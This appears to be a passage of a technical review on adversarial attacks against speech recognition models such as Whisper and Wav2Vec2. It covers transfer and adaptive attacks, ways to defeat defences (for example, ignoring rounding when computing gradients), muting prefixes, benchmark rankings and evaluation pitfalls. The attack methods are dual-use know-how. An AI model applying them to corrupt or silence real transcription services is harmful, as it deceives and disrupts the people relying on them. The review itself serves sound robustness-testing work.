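| The attacker computes perturbations on | Whisper medium, Polish | XLSR, Polish | Whisper medium, Portuguese | XLSR, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public model | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| A surrogate with the same defence, other data | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
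| A surrogate with the same defence and data | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| The target itself | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

Knowing the method closed more than half of the gap between using only the public model and having full white-box access. Having the target's training data as well added only four or five points. Attacking six versions of the surrogate at once, saved at different points in its training, added about two points over attacking a single surrogate.

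TransferBreaker also loses most of its lead over standard adversarial fine-tuning when the attacker adapts. In the six Polish and Portuguese cases, the average WER under attacks from the public model was 24.0% with TransferBreaker and 37.6% with the standard method. Under the adaptive attack, the averages were 43.1% and 45.0%. The code is public and the attacker needs only some speech in the right language, so a company deciding whether to rely on TransferBreaker should plan for a WER of 43.1% rather than 27.8%.

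The full method trains on two kinds of perturbation. Training on only those from the public model gave Whisper medium a Polish WER of 22.4% under the simple attack, slightly better than the full method's 24.2%. Under the adaptive attack, however, its WER was 57.6%, compared with 44.1% for the full method.

### When perturbations do not transfer

Xie and colleagues found almost no transfer from CTC models to Whisper. They tested four attacks against Whisper-small: their generator trained on Wav2Vec2, the same generator trained on HuBERT (another CTC model that takes the raw waveform as input), a version given the target model's transcript of the coming words instead of a prediction, and a universal perturbation.

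Whisper-small had a WER of about 4% on the clean recordings. The four attacks raised it to averages of between 4.4% and 4.6% across 12 combinations of listening time and delay. The highest single result was 5.3%. In each combination, at least half the recordings had no errors in the three perturbed seconds.

The same attacks did transfer between the two CTC models. Both models had a WER of about 2% on clean audio. Perturbations from the generator trained on Wav2Vec2 raised the average WER to 21.4% on Wav2Vec2 and 11.3% on HuBERT. Those from the generator trained on HuBERT raised it to 19.2% on HuBERT and 8.4% on Wav2Vec2. Even the universal perturbation computed on Wav2Vec2 produced a WER of 8.5% on HuBERT.

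Xie and colleagues attribute the perturbations' failure on Whisper to its architecture. They suggest that the decoder can use the surrounding words to correct damaged sounds, that the spectral front end responds to different features than a raw-waveform model does, and that clean speech on both sides of the three perturbed seconds helps. They conclude that encoder-decoder models such as Whisper seem substantially robust to perturbations computed on CTC models.

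### Whether shared weights explain the difference

The results of Nafez and colleagues show that Whisper's architecture does not protect it from transferred attacks in general. Perturbations computed on the public Whisper medium raised the average WER of its fine-tuned versions to 93.4%, though the surrogate and the target shared their architecture and starting weights.

| Surrogate and target | Shared starting weights | Both CTC or both encoder-decoder | Result on the target |
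|---|---|---|---|
| Public model and its fine-tuned version | Yes | Yes | WER 16.4% → 92.6% |
| Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT | No | Yes | WER 2% → 11.3%, or 8.4% in reverse |
| Whisper tiny.en and small.en, with a muting prefix | No | Yes | No recordings silenced |
| CTC models and Whisper-small | No | No | WER 4% → 4.4–4.6% |

Shared weights are the most likely reason transfer to fine-tuned models is so strong. Transfer doesn't always require them, though, since it also occurs between Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, which were trained separately. The two models have similar front ends and both learned to transcribe from the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech, which may make their gradients more similar than those of unrelated models.

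The muting prefixes seem to show that a shared architecture is not enough for a perturbation to transfer, but they give little indication of how well an untargeted perturbation would transfer from one size of Whisper to another. A muting prefix has to make one particular token the most likely output, and it can fail to do so on a new model even if it disturbs the transcription there. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work that found targeted attacks unlikely to transfer between real-world recognisers.

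The size of the gap also means little because the experiments differ so much. Nafez and colleagues optimised a separate perturbation for each recording and applied it to the full length. Xie and colleagues used a generator or a universal perturbation and changed only three seconds. Their radius was larger, at 20 dB instead of 27 dB, but their attacks had less effect to transfer because they were weaker even on the models they were trained on. The generator averaged 21.4% on Wav2Vec2, whereas PGD at 27 dB pushed XLSR above 100% in every language.

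They also didn't compute any perturbation on Whisper-small itself, so their experiment doesn't show whether the perturbations failed to transfer or the attack was too limited to harm that model at all. Whisper-small is unlikely to be resistant to attacks in general, since Olivier and Raj's PGD attack raised its WER from 2.0% to 61.5% at 40 dB. But that attack also covered whole recordings.

A fair test of transfer would use one strong attack, with the same radius and recordings, on pairs of models that differ in one respect at a time. A pair could be a public Whisper model and its fine-tuned version, two Whisper models of different sizes, or a CTC model and a Whisper model trained on the same speech. Nafez and colleagues tested transfer only from a public model to models derived from it, and Xie and colleagues tested it only between separately trained models. Until someone runs both kinds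 of test together, the evidence supports treating access to a public parent model as nearly as dangerous as white-box access to an undefended fine-tuned version, but not assuming that a model with no public relatives is safe.

### Private services

An attacker who can send audio to a private service can also use its answers to construct a perturbation. In an evolutionary attack, the attacker submits many slightly altered versions of a recording, keeps those that bring the output closest to the goal, and alters them again. Raina and colleagues list five such attacks on speech recognisers, published between 2018 and 2021. These attacks don't need gradients or a surrogate model, but a service can detect or limit a long series of nearly identical requests. Transfer attacks avoid this problem because they compute the perturbation without sending requests to the target.

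Transfer can also protect speakers' privacy. AudioShield, the privacy tool in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, relies on universal perturbations that also work against recognisers its makers cannot inspect. In the playback tests described earlier, it worked far better against Siri than against Alexa, so users who don't know which recogniser an eavesdropper has can't be sure it will protect them.

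## Testing a model's robustness and checking the test

A robustness test tries to find the highest error rate that an attacker could cause within a given radius. Nobody can compute that maximum for a large speech model, so evaluators run the strongest attacks they have and report the highest error rate they find. The true maximum may be higher, so a low reported rate can mean either that the model is robust or that the attacks were weak, and much of testing goes into determining which is the case.

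*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists the mistakes that had most often spoiled robustness tests, mostly on image classifiers. It warns against following the list blindly, because a completely ineffective defence could pass every check on it. Its main advice, adapted to speech, gives a six-step procedure.

1. State the threat model, including what the attacker knows about any defence. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows everything except secrets that the defender can easily replace and that nobody can work out by querying the model. Random noise drawn afresh for each input qualifies.
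2. Fix the data and the decoder. Choose the recordings before running any attack, and measure the clean word error rate (WER) on exactly those recordings. Keep the beam size, language setting, text normaliser and number format the same throughout.
3. Choose several radii, from one at which the attack barely matters to one at which it ruins the transcripts.
4. At each radius, add random noise of the same size as the perturbation and measure the WER again.
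5. Run more than one kind of attack, and keep the most harmful perturbation for each recording.
6. Plot WER against the radius, and give the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) that the perturbations actually had.

White-box attacks have to be computed separately for each model. For this reason, Shah and colleagues published most of the altered recordings in their benchmark but left out the adversarial ones. Testing a model on a downloaded set of attacked files measures only how well attacks made for another model transfer to it.

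The noise control should match the attack in size. Olivier and Raj added white noise only at 0 dB when they tested Whisper, so their results do not show how noise would affect the model at 35 and 40 dB, the levels they used for their L2 attacks. One random draw per recording is enough for this control. For a more demanding check, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations on each input. If any of them causes an error that the gradient attack missed, the attack needs improving.

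Keeping the worst result for each recording matters because different attacks can fail on different recordings. Suppose one attack ruins 50 of 100 transcripts and another ruins the other 50. Each has a 50% success rate, but an attacker with white-box access can try both and ruin all 100. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also recommends reporting the best attack on each input.

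Xie and colleagues set a good example for reporting the achieved perturbation size. For a target of 20 dB, they give a median of 20.03 dB and a standard deviation below 0.03 dB. They also report how many recordings they could use, which fell from 1,850 to 859 as the listening time and delay grew, because short recordings ended too soon to fit the perturbation. They therefore tested different settings on different sets of recordings, but the clean WER stayed at about 2%, so the longer recordings were probably no harder to transcribe.

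WER is a poor measure when the attacker wants to change only a few important words. In one Armory test, the target reverses the meaning of the original sentence, such as "he is a bad person" for "he is a good person". Changing that one word in five gives a WER of only 20%, so Armory counts how often the output contradicts the original. On DeepSpeech 2, the output did so for 5% of clean recordings, 53% of those attacked at 40 dB and 95% of those attacked at 30 dB.

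### How a weak attack imitates robustness

Armory's baseline for DeepSpeech 2 also shows how much a result can depend on the number of iterations. The baseline used Qin and colleagues' two-stage masked attack on 320 recordings. WER here compares the output with the attacker's target, so a lower WER means a stronger attack.

| Iterations | WER against the target |
|---|---|
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 20% |
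| 400 | 11% |

An evaluator who stopped at 100 iterations would have found most of the target words missing and might have called the model resistant. The error nearly halved again between 200 and 400, so even 400 may not have been enough. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations until the result stops improving.

The last figure, an "adversarial WER" of 11%, means that DeepSpeech 2 output the attacker's sentences almost as accurately as it normally transcribes speech. Its WER on the clean recordings was 10%, so a reader could easily mistake the 11% for a sign that the attack had no effect.

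Settings other than the radius can matter as much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested a defended image classifier that had reportedly kept 48% accuracy under attack. They kept the model and the radius the same and improved only the attack.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings, 10 steps | 48% |
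| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The same, repeated | 0% |

The original evaluation used ten steps of ε/10, which add up to only half the width of the allowed range.

Sometimes a second attack shows that the first one was weak. Armory ran PGD on DeepSpeech 2 once to raise the loss of the correct transcript and once to lower the loss of a random sentence of similar length. Both columns give the WER against the correct transcript on 100 recordings.

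| SNR | Untargeted PGD | Targeted PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 33% | 88% |
| 30 dB | 46% | 102% |
| 20 dB | 46% | 103% |

The untargeted attack's 46% is far from the worst case for DeepSpeech 2, because that attack could have used any perturbation that the targeted one found. Taken alone, the untargeted results wrongly suggest that the model keeps about half its words however loud the perturbation gets. Armory does not explain why the two attacks differ. One likely reason is that the untargeted loss can keep rising on words that are already wrong, whereas a full target sentence pushes the optimiser to change words throughout the transcript.

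Using the same attack settings for every model can also make a comparison unfair, because an attack may need more steps against one model than against another. Olivier and Raj compared architectures using a fixed number of steps for each attack. Transformers looked more robust than LSTMs, an older kind of network, under PGD, but less robust under Carlini and Wagner's attack.

### Adapting image attacks to transcripts

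Researchers who test image classifiers often use AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs little tuning. It must be adapted for speech recognition, because a classifier chooses one label from a fixed list, while a recogniser outputs a sequence of any length. Nafez and colleagues found no clear equivalent for two of the four attacks. One uses a loss that ranks the scores of all the classes. The other, FAB, searches for the nearest point on the boundary between classes.

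Nafez and colleagues kept the other two attacks. The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. To use it on speech, they only had to replace the classifier's loss with the CTC or cross-entropy loss. The second, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random squares of an image and keeps the changes that make the attack more effective. For speech, they changed squares in the spectrogram, each covering a range of times and frequencies, then converted the result back to a waveform and brought it within the radius. This attack tries to raise the WER directly. For each recording, they reported the worse of the two attacks' results.

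Carlini and Wagner's image attack also compares class scores, so Nafez and colleagues replaced that part with the transcription loss. Their untargeted version minimises

‖δ‖₂² − c · L(x + δ, y)

where y is the correct transcript. They ran it for 1,000 steps, used five rounds of binary search to choose c, and projected the perturbation with the highest WER into the radius.

They compared these attacks with their own 50-step PGD and with four attacks designed to transfer well. SAGO concentrates the perturbation on the parts of the recording that contain speech. ILAP first runs an ordinary attack and then exaggerates the change it caused inside the model. M-DI² and APGD+DI apply a random change, such as a time shift or a filter, at every step. The table gives the WER at 27 dB for models defended with TransferBreaker.

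| Attack | Whisper medium, Polish | XLSR, Polish | Whisper medium, Portuguese | XLSR, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 22.5% | 23.8% | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Carlini and Wagner, adapted | 23.5% | 23.2% | 23.7% | 29.4% |
| AutoAttack, adapted | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.4% | 28.7% |
| SAGO | 25.0% | 25.4% | 23.6% | 33.1% |
| M-DI² | 25.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% | 33.3% |
| ILAP | 23.6% | 24.1% | 22.1% | 31.2% |
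| APGD+DI | 26.0% | 26.3% | 24.9% | 34.3% |
| Nafez and colleagues' PGD | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |

The strongest and weakest attacks differ by only 3.5 to 5.6 percentage points in each column, which is good evidence that Nafez and colleagues did not choose an unusually weak attack for their main results. However, all eight attacks are transferred from the public model. Under direct attack, the defended models had a WER of 54% to 61%. The close agreement between the eight attacks is therefore reassuring only about attackers with the same kind of access.

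### How many recordings are enough

A success rate measured on a small sample can be far from the true rate. Olivier and Raj's targeted attack on the large Whisper model succeeded for 14 of 17 recordings, or 82.4%, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 96%. If the true success rate were 57%, 14 or more of the 17 attacks would succeed only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 96%, 14 or fewer would succeed equally rarely.

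For the small multilingual model, the attack succeeded on 9 of the 17 recordings, or 52.9%, with an interval of 28% to 77%. If both models were tested on the same recordings, the gap of nearly 30 percentage points between them is not quite significant at the usual 5% level. The strongest possible evidence of a difference would be five recordings on which the attack worked only on the large model and none on which it worked only on the small one, but a fair coin would land on the same side in all five tosses about 6% of the time.

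An evaluator needs about 250 recordings to estimate an attack's success rate to within five points when the rate is near 80%. At the 25 minutes per recording that Olivier and Raj report for Whisper medium, this would take a little over 100 hours on one processor. About 60 recordings would give a margin of ten points. Even if an attack fails on every one of 100 recordings, its true success rate could be as high as 3.6%.

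A confidence interval for WER needs a different calculation, because errors within one recording tend to occur together. One simple method, the bootstrap, draws 75 recordings at random from a test set of 75, allowing repeats, and computes the WER of the drawn set. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the 95% interval.

A single recording can also distort the average. If 75 recordings contain 20 words each and Whisper gets stuck in a loop on one of them, adding 200 words, the WER of the whole set rises by 13 points. In addition to the average, Xie and colleagues report the share of recordings on which the WER rose by more than a set amount.

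### Saving the audio

An attack computes the perturbation with high-precision numbers, but most audio files store 16-bit samples, so saving the perturbed audio usually rounds it. On a scale from −1 to 1, one 16-bit step is 1/32,768, or about 0.00003. If the original recording is already 16-bit, rounding affects only the perturbation.

The 40 dB perturbation in the earlier ten-second example has an amplitude of 0.0005, or 16 steps, so it survives a rounding error of about 0.3 steps. At 65 dB, the amplitude is 0.000028, slightly less than one step. The rounding error is then about a third as large as the perturbation, and if the perturbation's samples follow a bell curve, rounding sets about four in ten of them to zero. A targeted perturbation that only just worked before rounding would probably fail afterward.

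At the same SNR, a perturbation is more likely to be lost to rounding in a quiet recording. At a fifth of the volume, a 65 dB perturbation has an amplitude of less than a fifth of a quantization step, so almost every sample rounds back to its original value when the file is saved. The evaluator should therefore save each attacked file and reload it before transcribing it.

*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) and *WaveGuard* (2021), among others, test coarser rounding as a defence. With 8-bit samples, a rounding step is 0.008, about 16 times the amplitude of the 40 dB perturbation. But coarser rounding can make a model look safer than it is. A tiny change in a sample usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero and doesn't give PGD a direction in which to change the audio. An attacker can get around this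 by rounding the audio normally when running the model but ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient.

### Attacking the defence as well as the model

The attack on rounding is an adaptive attack, which means that the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence. Any evaluation of a defence needs an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* adds that designers should finish the defence before constructing the attack, and should construct a new attack if they later change the defence. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing only against an attacker who does not know the defence exists.

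A poor adaptive attack does not show that a defence is robust. Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and broke or substantially weakened every one using existing techniques, even though nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks.

One of the thirteen was the main defence in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*. The defence transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript, treating a large difference as a sign of an attack. The paper tested it against three adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues noticed that these sometimes failed even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. An unlimited attacker could replace the recording with someone speaking the target sentence, so the failures had to come from faults in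 the attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues optimised the recording so that the whole of it was transcribed as the target, and its first quarter, half and three quarters were transcribed as matching beginnings of the target. Their attack fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time. An attack with no size limit should always succeed, so they compared perturbation sizes instead of success rates. The median peak of the perturbation was 46 steps of the 16-bit scale, compared with 41 for a model without the defence, a difference of only 1 dB.

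When a defence adds randomness, the gradient changes with each random draw, so the attacker should average it over several draws at every step, as with simulated rooms. Averaging several finished perturbations is much less effective. Tramèr and colleagues found this mistake in the evaluation of an image defence, where accuracy under an adaptive attack had been reported as about 57%. When they computed the gradients properly, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defence.

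### Warning signs

Some results show that a test has gone wrong, or at least that it needs another look.

- The error does not rise with the radius. A larger radius allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the worst-case WER can never fall as the radius grows. Under an L2 limit of 0 dB, the attacker can even choose δ = −x, which cancels the speech completely. A WER well below 100% at that level means that the attack is missing much stronger perturbations.
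- Random noise does as much damage as the attack at the same SNR. Either the attack is not working, or the radius is so large that any loud sound would spoil the transcript.
- A weaker method beats a stronger one. If a single step does better than many, or if a transferred or gradient-free attack succeeds where the white-box attack fails, the defence may be blocking gradients. The reverse is only weak reassurance. Olivier and Raj's gradient-free genetic attack raised WER by just 8 to 20 points at 20 dB, so a model could block gradients and still withstand it.
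- An adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence. Knowing about the defence should help, so the attack probably doesn't suit it.
- A single score averages over very different radii. Shah and colleagues average their attack results over levels from 10 to 40 dB, a range in which the perturbation's amplitude varies by a factor of 32. Suppose that attacks at 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB raise one model's WER by 100, 100, 20 and 0 points, and another's by 70, 60, 50 and 40. Both average 55, but only the second model is vulnerable to the quietest attack.

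### What a report must state

A reader should be able to repeat the test and judge whether the attack was strong enough. This requires at least the following:

- the attacker's goal, access to the model and knowledge of any defence, and whether the attack covers one recording or many;
- the exact model version, number format, decoder settings and text normaliser;
- the dataset, the number of recordings, how the evaluator chose them and any that were left out;
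- the norm and formula behind each radius, and the spread of SNRs measured on the saved files;
- each attack's loss, step size, number of steps and number of random starts, with evidence that more steps would not have helped;
- the WER on clean speech, with random noise and under attack at every radius, with confidence intervals;
- for targeted attacks, the target sentences, the rule for counting a success and the SNR of the successful perturbations;
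- for attacks with no fixed radius, the typical size of perturbation needed;
- for a defence, the adaptive attack used and the result of attacking the same model without the defence;
- for playback tests, the room, distance, equipment and volume, the number of files and playbacks, and the WER for clean speech played the same way;
- some example transcripts, and the code and attacked audio where the evaluator can release them.

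## How speech recognition models compare under attack

Speech Robust Bench, a benchmark by Shah and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of speech recognition models under attack. Its first version, from March 2024, had 69 kinds of altered audio. The December 2024 version has 114 scenarios and covers more than 20 English models, from DeepSpeech to Whisper large-v2 and NVIDIA's Canary and Parakeet. Its rankings therefore describe models available two years ago.

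### What the benchmark measures

The clean recordings are English audiobooks from LibriSpeech, English talks from TEDLIUM and Spanish audiobooks. Shah and colleagues add noise, music or other voices, simulate rooms, apply filters, and change the speed or pitch, usually at four levels of severity. They also include synthetic speech and real recordings of accented speakers, meetings and dinner parties. They run both attacks, PGD computed separately for each recording and a universal perturbation, at 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB.

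The basic measure is the rise in WER over clean speech, in percentage points. For everything except the attacks, Shah and colleagues divide this rise by a difficulty score calculated from two automatic estimates of sound quality, so errors on audio that still sounds good count for more. Canary's WER, for example, was 205 points higher on accented Spanish than on clean Spanish audiobooks. Accented Spanish has a difficulty of 29.3 out of a nominal 100, so the normalised score is 205 / 0.293, or about 700.

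The attack results are not normalised, because each model receives different perturbations and would have a different difficulty score. A room score of 37 and an attack score of 31 are therefore in different units. Readers can compare the models' rankings in each column, but not the numbers across columns.

### Three columns, three orders

The table shows the main English models. Lower is better in every column.

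| Model | Clean WER | Room acoustics, normalised | Universal attack, rise in points | Per-recording attack, rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9% | 11.8 | 10.9 | 69.1 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0% | 15.3 | 14.8 | 61.7 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 6.0% | 13.5 | 8.4 | 71.2 |
| Wav2Vec2-large, self-trained | 7.7% | 26.3 | 7.0 | 41.0 |
| Whisper medium | 7.9% | 5.2 | 3.7 | 56.6 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 4.5 | 6.2 | 53.6 |
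| HuBERT XL | 8.4% | 26.4 | 13.9 | 36.8 |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | 17.9 | 2.7 | 88.5 |
| Wav2Vec2-large | 9.7% | 37.3 | 16.6 | 31.1 |

Wav2Vec2-large is the most robust model against per-recording attacks, although it is the least robust to room acoustics. Whisper large-v2 is the most robust to room acoustics but ranks only fourth of nine under the per-recording attack.

The room column combines simulated room impulse responses, measured ones, and artificial echoes with delays of up to a second. Average reverberation times in the simulated rooms range from 0.27 seconds at the mildest level to 1.33 seconds at the harshest. Canary, which led a public accuracy ranking at the time, was much more sensitive than the larger Whisper models to echoes and measured room responses. Shah and colleagues infer that Whisper's training data included speech from many acoustic environments. Such data would help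 with reverberation, but it gives no particular protection against a perturbation computed from the model's own gradients.

### How much of the reversal comes from one dataset

The attack scores in the main table are averages of the results for LibriSpeech and TEDLIUM, which differ sharply. The next table shows the rise in WER on each dataset under the per-recording attack.

| Model | LibriSpeech | TEDLIUM |
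|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.6 | 63.6 |
| Whisper medium | 51.9 | 61.3 |
| Whisper base | 96.7 | 80.3 |
| Wav2Vec2-large | 44.3 | 17.9 |
| Wav2Vec2-large, self-trained | 58.0 | 24.0 |
| HuBERT XL | 54.4 | 19.1 |
| Canary 1B | 61.7 | – |

On LibriSpeech, Whisper large-v2 had the smallest rise of any model with a separate result, and Wav2Vec2-large was less than a point behind. The apparent advantage of Wav2Vec2-large comes entirely from TEDLIUM. Shah and colleagues note that most Wav2Vec2 models did better on TEDLIUM and Whisper did worse, but still conclude from the averages that Wav2Vec2 models are the most robust to attack. Canary has no TEDLIUM result for this attack, so its 61.7 in the main table covers only LibriSpeech and can't be compared with the averages around it.

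### Was the attack equally strong against every model?

A model can rank as more robust than others simply because the attack works poorly on that kind of model. Several results suggest that this happened on TEDLIUM. White noise harmed Wav2Vec2-large about equally on the two datasets, with scores of 28.2 on LibriSpeech and 24.7 on TEDLIUM, but the effect of the attack fell from 44.3 points on LibriSpeech to 17.9 on TEDLIUM. The model was the same, so the attack may have found less effective perturbations for the TEDLIUM talks.

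An average rise of 17.9 points over four levels is a total of about 72 points, so if the damage grew with the radius, the rise at 20 dB was at most half of that, or 36 points. The stronger attack by Nafez and colleagues raised the WER of XLSR, a related model, by 83 to 90 points with a smaller perturbation, at 27 dB, though in other languages. Shah and colleagues explain how they set the radius but do not give the number of attack steps or show that more steps would have made no difference.

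CTC models may be particularly prone to this problem. In Armory's tests of DeepSpeech 2, a CTC model, untargeted PGD did far less damage than PGD aimed at a random sentence. The benchmark uses only the untargeted version.

Word error rate (WER) can make Whisper look worse because a decoder stuck in a loop keeps adding words, and each one counts as an error. Whisper tiny's WER on Spanish rose by 270 points to 293%. Substitutions and deletions can account for at most 100%, so the model inserted on average at least 1.9 words per spoken word. The benchmark's ranking under per-recording attacks is therefore weak evidence that one architecture is safer than another.

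### Universal perturbations

The universal attack affects Whisper base the least of the main models, although the per-recording attack affects it the most. Averaged over both English datasets, the rise under the universal attack was 11.9 points for tiny, 2.7 for base, 5.3 for small, 3.7 for medium and 6.2 for large-v2. These figures show no steady trend with model size, although Shah and colleagues suggest that universal perturbations generalise less well on smaller Whisper models.

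The results also vary greatly between datasets. HuBERT-large's WER rose by 34.9 points on LibriSpeech and 0.7 on TEDLIUM, while the WER of the English-only Whisper tiny rose by 9.4 points on LibriSpeech and 51.7 on TEDLIUM. The attack uses a set of development recordings (500 for LibriSpeech) to search for a single perturbation, and it stops after a fixed number of passes even if it has not reached its goal. These differences could mean that the search succeeded in some cases and failed in others.

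A model with a low score here can still be vulnerable to other universal attacks. Whisper medium's WER rose by only 3.7 points, yet the muting prefix that Raina and colleagues computed for that model left 97.8% of its transcripts empty.

### Size, training data, design and accuracy

Shah and colleagues looked for properties that correlate with robustness by plotting the rise in WER against model size, hours of training data and clean WER for more than 20 English models. Nine of the models are versions of Whisper, so the points are far from independent.

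**Size** is the best-supported explanation for differences in robustness, though mainly within one family. All the multilingual Whisper models were trained on the same 680,000 hours of audio, and on LibriSpeech the rise in error rate under attack fell from 96.7 points for base to 71.1 for small, 51.9 for medium and 43.6 for large-v2. Olivier and Raj's 2022 study of Whisper found the same order. Size does not explain differences between families. The average rise was 31.1 points for Wav2Vec2-large, which has 317 million parameters, and 71.2 for Parakeet CTC, which has 1.1 billion.

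**Training data** had only a minor influence in the regressions. Among three Wav2Vec2 models of identical size, those trained on more data suffered more damage from the per-recording attack on LibriSpeech. WER rose by 44.3 points for the model trained on 960 hours of speech, 58.0 points for the one trained on 60,000 hours with self-training (in which a model also learns from machine-made transcripts), and 61.0 points for the one trained on 63,000 hours. The paper's abstract describes self-training as helpful for robustness, which fits the results for noise, rooms and universal attacks but not those for per-recording attacks.

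When Shah and colleagues grouped the models by **design**, CTC models had the smallest rise in error rate under attack, while transducers did best on ordinary noise and distortion. A transducer, or RNN-T, can transcribe speech as it arrives and takes its earlier output into account. The two Parakeet models are a better test of design because they have the same size and amount of training data. The rise was 71.2 points for the CTC version and 69.1 for the transducer, so the CTC group's advantage probably comes from Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. Those models also share self-supervised pretraining and raw-waveform input, and the attack may have been weaker against them.

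**Clean accuracy** correlated with robustness to noise and distortion, and much more weakly with robustness to attacks. Among the nine models in the main table, clean WER had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise in WER under the per-recording attack, so less accurate models tended to be slightly more robust. Nine models are too few to establish such a weak correlation, but it suggests that the positive relationship in the full set depends on models such as DeepSpeech and SpeechT5, which transcribe clean speech poorly and also do badly under attack.

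### Earlier comparisons give a different answer

Olivier and Raj compared architectures in a more carefully controlled design in 2022. They tested two encoder-decoder models, one built from LSTMs and one from transformers, then tested each encoder on its own with CTC decoding. All the models were trained on LibriSpeech. The table gives the results of Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack and of a gradient-free genetic attack at about 20 dB, each on 100 recordings.

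| Model | Exact target | Average SNR, targeted | Rise in WER, genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 66% | 14 dB | 20.5 points |
| LSTM encoder, CTC | 91% | 23 dB | 18.1 points |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 100% | 37 dB | 17.5 points |
| Transformer encoder, CTC | 100% | 40 dB | 14.8 points |
| Wav2Vec2 base, fine-tuned on 100 hours | 100% | 35 dB | 6.9 points |
| Wav2Vec2 base, fine-tuned on 960 hours | 100% | 35 dB | 13.1 points |
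| Wav2Vec2-large | 100% | 32 dB | 8.2 points |

Adding a decoder made the targeted attack harder, and Olivier and Raj found the same under untargeted PGD. The benchmark's result for CTC and encoder-decoder models was the opposite. Olivier and Raj warn that a deeper model may only make the gradients less useful to the attack.

*Hear No Evil*, a study of training one model on several tasks, gives similar evidence for targeted attacks. Joint training moved the output further from the attacker's target, by up to 59.9 points compared with a CTC baseline but 17.3 compared with an attention decoder. If both figures refer to the same jointly trained model, the CTC baseline was easier to push toward the attacker's target than the attention decoder.

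The genetic attack affected the three Wav2Vec2 models the least. Because this attack does not use gradients, misleading gradients cannot explain the result, which supports the claim that Wav2Vec2 has some real robustness. But the genetic attack was weak against every model, and the targeted attack succeeded on all three Wav2Vec2 models with perturbations at 32 to 35 dB.

Details that the usual labels for models leave out can affect robustness as much as the architecture does. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on four SpeechBrain models, using 300 recordings per model. Two of the models were nearly identical encoder-decoders that differed in their word-piece vocabularies and language models. The attack succeeded on 88.3% of recordings for one, with an average segmental SNR of 9.3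 dB, and on 98.3% for the other, with an average of 19.4 dB.

Pizzi and colleagues also retrained each model on speech with altered speed, added background noise and reverberation. This cut the more resistant encoder-decoder's WER on noisy speech from 19.5% to 11.5% and the attack's success rate against it from 88.3% to 74.0%. The attack still succeeded every time against their transformer and wav2vec models, with perturbations of almost the same size as before. They found no clear connection between a model's WER on clean speech and the attack's success. Training on noise can therefore help against attacks, but a model's robustness to noise is a poor predictor of how much it helps.

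### Pretrained models share a weakness

Olivier and Raj found that self-supervised pretraining made perturbations transfer unusually well. At 25 dB, PGD perturbations computed on the Wav2Vec2 base model fine-tuned on 960 hours raised the WER of the 100-hour version from 6.3% to 80.0%. Perturbations computed on the 100-hour version raised the WER of the 960-hour version from 3.5% to 84.4%. When perturbations were transferred between a transformer and an LSTM that shared no weights, the WER was only 14.1%.

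Targeted perturbations also transferred in part. With those computed on Wav2Vec2-large, the base model's output had a WER of 62.7% against the attacker's sentence, even though the two models differed in size and starting weights. Between the other kinds of model, the WER was at least 85%, so the output contained almost none of the target sentence.

An attacker did not even need a model that could transcribe. Let c(x) be the vectors that the pretrained Wav2Vec2 base encoder produces for a recording. Olivier and Raj used PGD to maximise

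‖c(x + δ) − c(x)‖₂², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This attack pushes the encoder's representation of the speech away from the original and requires no transcript. At 20 dB, it raised the WER of the two fine-tuned base models to 82.3% and 96.4%, but the WER of Wav2Vec2-large rose to only 10.0%. A model can therefore do comparatively well in a benchmark and still be easy to attack through the public encoder it was fine-tuned from.

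### Languages and speakers

Every multilingual model that Shah and colleagues attacked in both English and Spanish did worse in Spanish. The per-recording attack raised the WER of Whisper large-v2 by 43.6 points on English audiobooks and 65.0 points on Spanish ones. The increases were 61.7 and 84.3 points for Canary, and 44.6 and 53.8 points for MMS-1B. The Spanish recordings were about twice as long on average, so the gap may not be due to language alone.

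*Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger, 2022) compares English and German versions of DeepSpeech. Carlini and Wagner's attack usually needed fewer steps and quieter perturbations to fool the German model. With masking added, neither language was consistently easier to attack. The English model was trained on about 1,000 hours of speech and had a WER of 8.3%, compared with about 160 hours and 15.1% for the German model. Markert and colleagues argue that accuracy alone cannot explain the difference, but comparing two models cannot separate the effect of a language from the effect of its training data.

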